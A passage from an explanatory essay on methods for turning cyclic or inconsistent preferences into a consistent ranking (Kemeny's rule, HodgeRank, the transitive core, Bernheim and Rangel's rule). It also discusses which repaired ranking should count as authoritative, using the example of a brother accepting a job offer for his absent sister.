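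- b = (0.9 − 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.20
- c = (0.2 − 0.9) ÷ 3 = −0.23

An option's score is its total margin of victory minus its total margin of defeat, divided by three. The resulting ranking is B, A, C, which came third under Kemeny's rule and goes against two of the student's three majorities. B comes first, even though it lost to A, because it beat C by such a large margin.

The scores cannot reproduce the margins exactly:

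| Preference | Margin | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.47 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.47 |

The margins add up to 1.4, and a third of that, 0.47, is left over on every link. This leftover is the cyclic part of her preferences. No scores could account for it, because differences in scores always add up to zero around a loop. The squared margins total 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.94, and the squared leftovers total 3 × 0.47², or about 0.65. Measured by squares, the cyclic part is therefore about 70 per cent of the whole.

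Jiang and colleagues think a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and use the size of the leftover part as one. With a leftover part of 70 per cent, they would warn against relying on the ranking B, A, C at all. They also stress that cycles need not be errors. In larger sets of options, the leftover part can show where a ranking is still useful. If a person's preferences cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, she may still clearly prefer every food in one group to every food in the other.

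The method depends on margins measuring strength of preference well, but a high percentage may show only that a comparison is easy. If one lottery always paid ten pence more than another, the student would probably choose it every time. Its margin would then be 1, the largest possible, though she would barely care which one she got. Jiang and colleagues list other ways to turn choices into strengths, including the logarithm of the odds. With that measure, the student's ranking is still B, A, C, but the cyclic part falls from 70 to 57 per cent.

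Both methods let a third option affect how two others compare. Without C, least-squares scoring would put A above B, because the only evidence left would be that people chose A over B 65 times to 35. Without B, Kemeny's rule would put C above A. This is hard to avoid because, by Arrow's theorem, a method that looked at each pair separately would have to give up another of Arrow's conditions.

### Leaving out the doubtful comparisons

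A more cautious approach is to keep only the preferences that survive some test and accept gaps elsewhere. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a test that uses third options. A person's preference for A over B passes if two things are true of every other option Z:

1. If she finds Z at least as good as A, she also finds Z at least as good as B.
2. If she finds B at least as good as Z, she also finds A at least as good as Z.

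None of the student's majority preferences passes:

| Preference | Third option | Why the preference fails |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | C | She prefers C to A, but not C to B |
| B over C | A | She prefers A to B, but not A to C |
| C over A | B | She prefers B to C, but not B to A |

The transitive core therefore leaves all three lotteries unranked. Nishimura proves that it is the only rule that meets six conditions, one of which is that the labels on the options should not matter. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle looks exactly as it did before, so a rule that kept one of the preferences would have to keep all three, and with them the cycle. The preferences look alike only because the test ignores the percentages, treating a preference she showed 95 per cent of the time the same as one she showed 60 per cent of the time.

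Nishimura suggests treating a person as indifferent between two options if she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, rather than going by the majority of her choices. The student did this with every pair, so she would count as indifferent between all three lotteries. Under the transitive core, they would then be equally good instead of unranked.

The test works much better when a contradiction comes from limited perception. Suppose the coffee drinker in the earlier example notices only differences of more than 50 grains of sugar. She can't tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain. But she prefers the cup with no sugar to a cup with 51 grains, and she can't tell the cup with one grain from the cup with 51. We can infer that the unsweetened cup is slightly better for her than the cup with one grain. Repeating such comparisons recovers her complete ranking of the thousand cups,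 including differences she can't taste.

With other contradictions, the test can discard too much. The person imagined earlier, who ranks 102 options consistently except that she prefers the bottom one to the top one, has a hundred cycles. Kemeny's rule would reverse that one preference. The transitive core would keep her ranking of the hundred middle options but leave the top and bottom options unranked against all the others. The transitive core is more useful for people whose cycles come from regret. Nishimura shows that, for them, it always ranks one lottery above another if the first pays at least as much in every case and more in some.

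Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest a rule that never overrules a choice. It ranks X above Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available. Since the student chose each lottery over each of the others at least five times, the rule ranks nothing in her full record. Even if we pretend that she always made her majority choices, her three choices between pairs would leave the cycle intact. The rule also needs to know what she takes when she can have any of the three:

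| Taken from all three | Preferences that survive | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| A | A over B, B over C | A and C |
| B | B over C, C over A | A and B |
| C | C over A, A over B | B and C |

If she takes A, for example, she has chosen it while C was available, so the rule can no longer rank C above A. It cannot rank A above C either, because she picks C when those are the only two options. In any cycle, her choice from the full set removes the link that ranked another option above it, so the rule cannot produce a cycle if we observe her choice from every possible menu. The result can still fail to be transitive, as in the top row, where the rule does not rank A and C, but it leaves at least one option that nothing beats.

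Bernheim and Rangel's rule treats a single exception as decisive, so it can go badly wrong when some menus are rare. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that can be illustrated with 100 choices. A person picks A over B 45 times, B over C 45 times, C over A five times, and B from all three five times. The swaps method ranks them A, B, C, overruling only ten choices. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks C above A, because she never picks A when C is available. The transitive core, applied to the preferences her choices reveal, ranks B above A.

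One could also leave the preferences as they are. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person by two relations. One contains only the rankings she finds easy, and is transitive but may have gaps. The other contains all her choices between pairs, and is complete but may have cycles. The two must cohere, so if she easily ranks B above C and chooses C over A, she must also choose B over A. The student usually chooses A over B, so if we go by her majority choices, even her preference for B over C cannot count as easy. For lotteries, *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) looks for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and coheres with the rest.

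### Preferences as graphs

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) used seven criteria to compare two methods for repairing inconsistent preferences. A person's preferences are represented as a diagram with a point for each option and an arrow from each preferred option to the one she likes less. A missing arrow marks a gap in her preferences. One method is to find the complete ranking that requires adding and removing the fewest arrows. The other is to treat all arrows as equally strong, apply HodgeRank, and order the options by score.

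| Criterion | Fewest changes | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences as they are | Yes | Yes |
| Can produce every possible ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Remains practical to compute with many options | No | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | No | Only if ties are allowed |
| Never gives an unmanageable number of answers | No | Only if ties are allowed |
| Keeps every consistent part in at least one answer | No | No |
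| Keeps a group on top if she prefers all its members to everything else | Yes | Probably |

The word "probably" is there because the claim has been checked by computer for every diagram with up to five options and for random samples of larger ones, but has not been proved. niplav found no clear winner.

The least familiar criterion is preserving every consistent part of the original preferences. Suppose someone has consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. Ideally, repairing her preferences would not change how she ranks fruits. A method can return several rankings, so the criterion requires only that each consistent part appear unchanged in at least one of them.

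niplav proves that no method can meet this criterion while always keeping the number of answers manageable. The proof uses a stack of three-option cycles, where the person prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one:

1. A consistent part can include only one link from each cycle, because two links would require a third that contradicts her actual preference. With *n* cycles, there are therefore 3ⁿ ways to pick a largest possible consistent part.
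2. A ranking can preserve at most two links from each cycle, so it can contain at most 2ⁿ of these parts.
3. Covering all of them takes at least 3ⁿ ÷ 2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ rankings.

Ten cycles, or 30 options, need at least 58 rankings, and 20 cycles need more than 3,300. No method can therefore meet the criterion and remain quick to compute, since just listing the rankings would take too long. With three job offers, two rankings are enough to preserve every link in the single cycle, but the woman would still need to choose between the two rankings.

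Even without that criterion, the smallest repair is often not unique. In a cycle with equal margins, reversing any of the three links is an equally small change. The woman with the job offers has such a cycle if she gives her criteria equal weight. Her three possible repairs are then tied under Kemeny's rule, and HodgeRank gives every job a score of zero. To break the tie, she would need information that her choices don't contain, such as a meta-preference for caring less about money.

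Missing arrows make the problem worse. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft, includes an example with seven options and only seven arrows, five of which form a loop. This example has 49 equally small repairs. The average number of equally small repairs was about four across all possible diagrams with three options, and about 40 in a random sample of diagrams with six. These repairs made up 66 per cent of all possible rankings with three options but only about 6 per cent with six, so the six-option preferences still ruled out most rankings.

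None of this yet deals with the Allais pattern. niplav could not find a way to represent preferences between lotteries that was rich enough to include violations of independence and simple enough to compute with. The study also uses the axioms of expected utility theory as its target for convenience, without endorsing them as the ideal of rationality.

### Choosing a method

A consistent ranking is always available, even if only by picking one at random. Formal methods do better because they stay close to the person's choices, but they measure closeness differently. For the student's data, the results are:

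| Method | Result | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule and the swaps index | A, B, C | The choices that fit the ranking worst are errors |
| HodgeRank | B, A, C | How often she chooses an option shows how strongly she prefers it |
| Transitive core, using majorities | Nothing ranked | It is better to leave out a preference than to keep one that conflicts with others |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule, using majorities, if she takes A from all three | A over B, B over C | No ranking should contradict a choice she has made |

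Some of these assumptions are partly matters of fact. If the student took much longer to choose between C and A than between the other pairs, and changed her answers when asked to check them, there would be more reason to treat her choices of C as errors. If she would pay £5 to swap C for B but only ten pence to swap B for A, there would be more reason to give extra weight to her preference for B over C.

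But these facts don't always settle which method to use. Suppose the student makes no slips and we know exactly how strong each preference is. We still have to decide whether a strong preference for B over C is a reason to rank B above A, even though she prefers A to B. We also have to decide whether it is worse to overrule her or to leave her without an answer. These are judgements about what matters in helping someone choose, and welfare economists disagree about who should make them.

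A person who already has a favourite can exploit this freedom. If the student wants B, she can use HodgeRank and truthfully report that a formula put B first. She can also influence the result after choosing the method. niplav shows that a voter can change HodgeRank's ranking in her favour by exaggerating the strength of her preferences, and someone reporting on her own preferences could do the same without fully admitting it to herself.

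## Which resolution should be treated as authoritative?

Suppose the three employers want an answer by Friday and the woman is trekking without a phone signal. Before she left, she asked her brother to accept an offer for her if she wasn't back in time. He knows her reasons well, and he thinks careful reflection could lead her to either of two rankings. The *pay ranking* is bank, council, museum. The *interest ranking* is museum, bank, council. Each is consistent and keeps two of her three original preferences. Her brother has to act on one of them, so he needs to know what could give it authority over the other.

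### Ask her ideal self

He could try to work out what an ideal version of her would recommend, like Railton's better-informed adviser. To compare the bank with the museum, this ideal self would have to know what it is like to work at each.

Several philosophers doubt that one person could know both. Velleman criticised Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), and Sobel called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel writes that he and the other critics could not see how anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like, because a new kiss would no longer be her first.

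Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) starts from choices that affect what a person will come to love and hate, such as the choice between a life in the arts and a life in business. Kurt Norlin, reviewing the article for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, explains why she thinks such choices are harder than choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of character from appreciating a life of ignoring them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and adds that she might accept a theory that asked people to know only as much as they can.

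That lower standard is probably enough for the bank and the museum, but the woman's ideal self may still be unable to choose. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reports in *Against utilitarianism* that Stephen Campbell, who defends the ideal self, would have it compare lives in pairs and use points to break any ties or cycles. So even a defender allows that the ideal self's judgements might contain them. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. In that case the woman has no ranking of the bank and the museum, and her brother still doesn't know which to accept.

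### Why idealise at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised a more basic problem. People who appeal to an ideal self usually believe that things are good for a person *because* she wants them. But we normally improve an instrument because it can be wrong about something independent of it. We replace a watch's battery because the watch can show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if the museum is good for the woman because she wants it, it is unclear why her brother should look beyond what she wants now. If he consults her ideal self because it is more likely to be right, he seems to assume there is a right answer that doesn't depend on what she wants.

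Sobel replies that there is a fact to get right, which is what each option would be like. Similarly, in a careful ice-cream test, the testers might cleanse the taster's palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours so that she tastes each one properly. They don't need any view about which flavour she ought to like. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing. He also thinks it unlikely that philosophers chose full information to get convenient answers, because nobody can predict much about what a fully informed person would want. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

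Sobel's reply gives the brother a good reason to correct his sister's mistakes about the jobs. If she imagines studying paintings all day but the museum mostly needs a fundraiser, she is attracted to a job that doesn't exist. But he has assumed that she could reach either ranking with an accurate picture of all three jobs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one ranking to the other. Similarly, even a perfect ice-cream test might show that the taster has no favourite.

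### Ask what she wants to want

The woman may be undecided about the jobs but know what kind of person she wants to be. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) discusses a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference. If the woman wishes she cared less about money, her brother has a reason to follow her ranking of the jobs by interest and accept the museum job.

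The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI could use such meta-preferences to infer what people value. Where someone's choices violated transitivity or independence, the AI would work out how she would resolve the conflict if asked. If she didn't know why consistency might matter, it would derive several consistent sets of preferences from her choices and have her pick one. A critic asked what there was to resolve if she had no consistent preferences underneath. Armstrong thinks that people's immediate preferences are intransitive, that a more rational part of them sometimes steps in to prevent losses, and that their decisions depend heavily on which options they see first. If he is right, she would be creating a resolution when she answered the AI, and she might have created a different one if the questions had come in a different order.

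Another problem is that a wish about one's preferences is itself a preference, so it is unclear why it should overrule the others. Gary Watson made this objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), and Sobel notes that Smith similarly saw no reason for a Humean to favour second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. If the woman's wish to care less about money needs support from a further wish, that wish will need support too, and so on. Frankfurt thought a person could end this regress by committing herself decisively to one desire. But then the desire's authority comes from her commitment, and she could have committed herself to a job without having any wish about her wishes.

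Meta-preferences can conflict as well. She might wish she cared less about money, which favours the museum, and also wish she were someone her parents could rely on in old age, which favours the bank. A wish to have more time for her friends would favour the council. If she would rather be dependable than unworldly, unworldly than sociable, and sociable than dependable, her meta-preferences form a cycle too. She may also have a wish for bad reasons. For example, if her friends despise bankers, she may want to care less about money only because she is ashamed.

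Rosati objected that theories of the ideal self identify a person with her current motives and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that personal ideals are among a person's motives. If so, her brother should take her ideals into account. One clear ideal that she stands by could break the tie between the two rankings, but if her ideals conflict, he has the same problem as before.

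### Let her decide now

She may have left instructions endorsing either a result ("take the museum") or a procedure ("do whatever I'd decide after a month's thought"). If a month's thought could lead to either ranking, she would also have to tell him how to choose between them.

Savage faced this problem after making Allais's choices. To become consistent, his axioms allowed him to take either the safer gamble in both pairs or the riskier one in both. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how he decided. He considered another choice, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, and preferred the certain sum. He seems to have felt surer of this preference than of his original choices, so he took the safer gamble in both pairs, although the old combination still attracted him. Infante and colleagues do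 not object to this, but they see no reason to think that it led him to the one correct answer. Someone who felt surest about a different choice might have taken both riskier gambles.

Suppose the woman had asked her brother to follow the month's-thought procedure and to break any tie by pay. She gets home on Thursday, hears that the answer is the bank, and refuses. He may have left out something important, or her refusal may be the kind of quick reaction she wanted a month's thought to correct. The procedure is useless if she accepts its result only when she likes it. But if she can never reject the result, an instruction she gave before a holiday could commit her to a job she hates. She could avoid both problems by deciding in advance what would justify a refusal, such as an error about one of the jobs or a consideration her brother had overlooked.

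Philosophers disagree about how much a refusal matters in itself. On Rosati's view, a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's illustration, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Sobel thinks the connection can be looser, since travellers ask locals to recommend restaurants and don't find the advice alien just because they have never wanted the dishes. The examples differ in whether the actual person would come to like what is recommended. So the brother should tell his sister what he knows about the bank and see whether she changes her mind. If she could want the job only by becoming a very different person, Rosati's objection is much more serious.

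### Trust choices made in good conditions

Economists have traditionally avoided this question by deferring to people's choices. Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can keep this anti-paternalist ideal when people's choices don't fit a single preference relation. A common answer is to disregard choices made in bad conditions.

To improve their rule of never overruling a choice, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that an analyst first discard choices that someone made while unable to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. Economists call the remaining choices the *welfare-relevant domain*. If the woman had preferred the museum to the bank only once, late at night and after misreading the museum's hours, her brother could discard that preference and use the pay ranking.

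Economists also treat revised choices as evidence. According to Infante and colleagues, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker recommended in 2001 that professionals interview clients who give inconsistent answers and ask them to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often changed their choices when they saw a clash, at least for some axioms. But we can't use a revision to choose between the two rankings if the woman might revise either way.

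It is also hard to know which choices to discard. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They wanted to know, among other things, whether the common ratio effect reflects what people value or is something a better decision-maker would correct on their behalf:

| Test | When it counts against a choice | Result for the common ratio effect |
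|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person has misunderstood the options | No sign that the effect needs correcting |
| Confidence | The person doubts her own choice | Choices *without* the effect need correcting |
| Matching | The same pattern appears in similar tasks without risk, where it is plainly wrong | The effect needs correcting |

The test of understanding also missed many objectively wrong choices in the tasks without risk. The test of confidence had a different weakness, because people often reported low confidence when they found two options almost equally good or were unsure how a gamble would turn out. The woman might well feel unsure about the museum without having made a mistake.

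Bernheim and colleagues note that, under classical liberal principles, overruling a free choice requires strong proof. They also doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone who understood their options and chose well by their own standards should have had different standards. If a woman is choosing between jobs, for example, her brother can check whether she knows the salaries and journey times, but he can't test whether pay should matter more to her than interesting work.

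### Is there a consistent person inside?

Infante and colleagues object to the idea that economists can recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of her errors, a method they call *preference purification*, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Kahneman's objection to Plott applies here too, because nobody explains why the agent inside is consistent.

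Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who owned a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show that either price is a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. If two companies sell the same electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff because the price list confused her, we can safely assume that she wanted to pay less.

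Infante and colleagues imagine a man named Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows everything about how the cake would taste and how the fruit would affect his health, but there may be no formula for weighing pleasure against health. If so, he could still feel inclined to take whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't see what principle of sound reasoning he would violate by doing so.

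Even if a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up, and an arbitrary ranking would not show what Joe had wanted all along. SuperReasoner also doesn't need a complete ranking to avoid a money pump, since he could refuse every exchange.

Hausman defended purification, although Infante and colleagues acknowledged in their reply, *On the Econ within*, that he didn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent if we appeal to structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This may answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't help the woman's brother, because her attitudes would fit together under either of her possible rankings.

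Infante and colleagues don't object to an adviser making someone's preferences consistent because he has to act, as long as he doesn't claim to have found her true preferences. They call this *regularisation* and compare it to fitting untidy data into a model. A model of unemployment may need one home address for each worker, although some workers have two homes and others have none. The modeller has to assign these workers an address, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where they really live.

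Sugden's alternative, the *opportunity criterion*, values people's opportunities to choose, whatever they choose and however inconsistently, instead of ranking options by preference. Sugden points out that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. The woman's brother should therefore try to get all three deadlines extended, so that she can decide when she comes home. If every employer refuses to wait, the criterion may not help him. It also can't easily rank sets of options that only partly overlap. For example, if he could keep open either the bank and the council or the bank and the museum, neither set would contain everything in the other.

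### Act without a single authority

Her brother might conclude that neither ranking has authority over the other. He still has several ways to decide.

Both rankings put the bank above the council, so he can turn down the council without deciding which ranking is better. The rankings disagree about the other two pairs, so he still has to choose between the bank and the museum. Acting on shared verdicts is safe, but it often doesn't settle the choice. Bernheim and Rangel likewise told planners to accept any ambiguity that remained.

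To go further, he could give each ranking a say and look for a compromise. Suppose he marks the jobs from 0 to 10 as she would see them after reaching each ranking:

| | Pay ranking | Interest ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Council | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Museum | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights, the bank wins easily because it is never worse than second. If he thinks she is more likely to reach the interest ranking, he can give that ranking more weight, but the museum comes first only if the weight is above 77 per cent. This threshold depends on the marks. If the bank scored only 2 under the interest ranking, 56 per cent would be enough. He has no better basis for choosing these marks than she had for weighting her criteria.

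A real bargain might also change the options. The bank might let her work four days a week for £48,000, leaving a day to volunteer at the museum. She would earn £8,000 more than the museum pays and still do some of the work that interests her most.

Finally, he can choose and take responsibility. If he accepts the bank job, he should tell her, "I had to pick one, and this was my reason," rather than "This is what you really wanted." If she chose the museum job herself and committed to it, she might become someone who cares most about interesting work. Her brother can accept a job for her, but he can't make that commitment for her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists "passivity" among the problems he sees with ideal selves, and someone who only tries to predict what she would want may indeed never make up her mind.

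### When may he overrule her?

Suppose the woman finds a phone signal on Thursday night. She is tired and in a hurry, and she tells him to accept the museum. He thinks she would probably choose the bank if she slept on it. Even if he is right about what is best for her, he needs a further reason to act against what she has just said.

Hausman and Brynn Welch treat rational persuasion as the limit of acceptable influence. On their view, the brother may give her facts and arguments, because she keeps control of her own judgement. He would reduce that control if he exploited a weakness in her reasoning, for example by describing the bank last because she tends to pick whatever she heard last. He would reduce it much more if he accepted the bank without telling her.

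Infante and colleagues compare two ways of justifying interference. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate takes charge without claiming that the child is mistaken about wanting it. Advocates of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, prefer to say that they make people better off by those people's own standards. The brother can't use the second justification. Reflection could lead his sister to choose either job, so he can't claim that his choice is the one she would endorse.

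If she had said before leaving, "Ignore anything I tell you from the mountain," she would have given him some permission to wait or even to overrule her. He would still have to judge whether she had changed her mind about that instruction too.

Although their arguments differ, the five answers agree that he has no good reason to take the council, and that he may correct her factual mistakes if he can reach her. They also agree that he can't choose between the two rankings on grounds of consistency, since both are consistent. If she understands the jobs and insists on the museum, even an appeal to her ideal self gives him no case for the bank, because her ideal self might have chosen the museum too.

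The answers differ if he can't reach her by Friday and the employers won't wait. Under the compromise he would choose the bank, but her having a settled wish to care less about money would be a reason to choose the museum. If he knows of no such wish, he could also consider which job she could more easily leave, so that she has a real chance to reverse his decision when she gets home.
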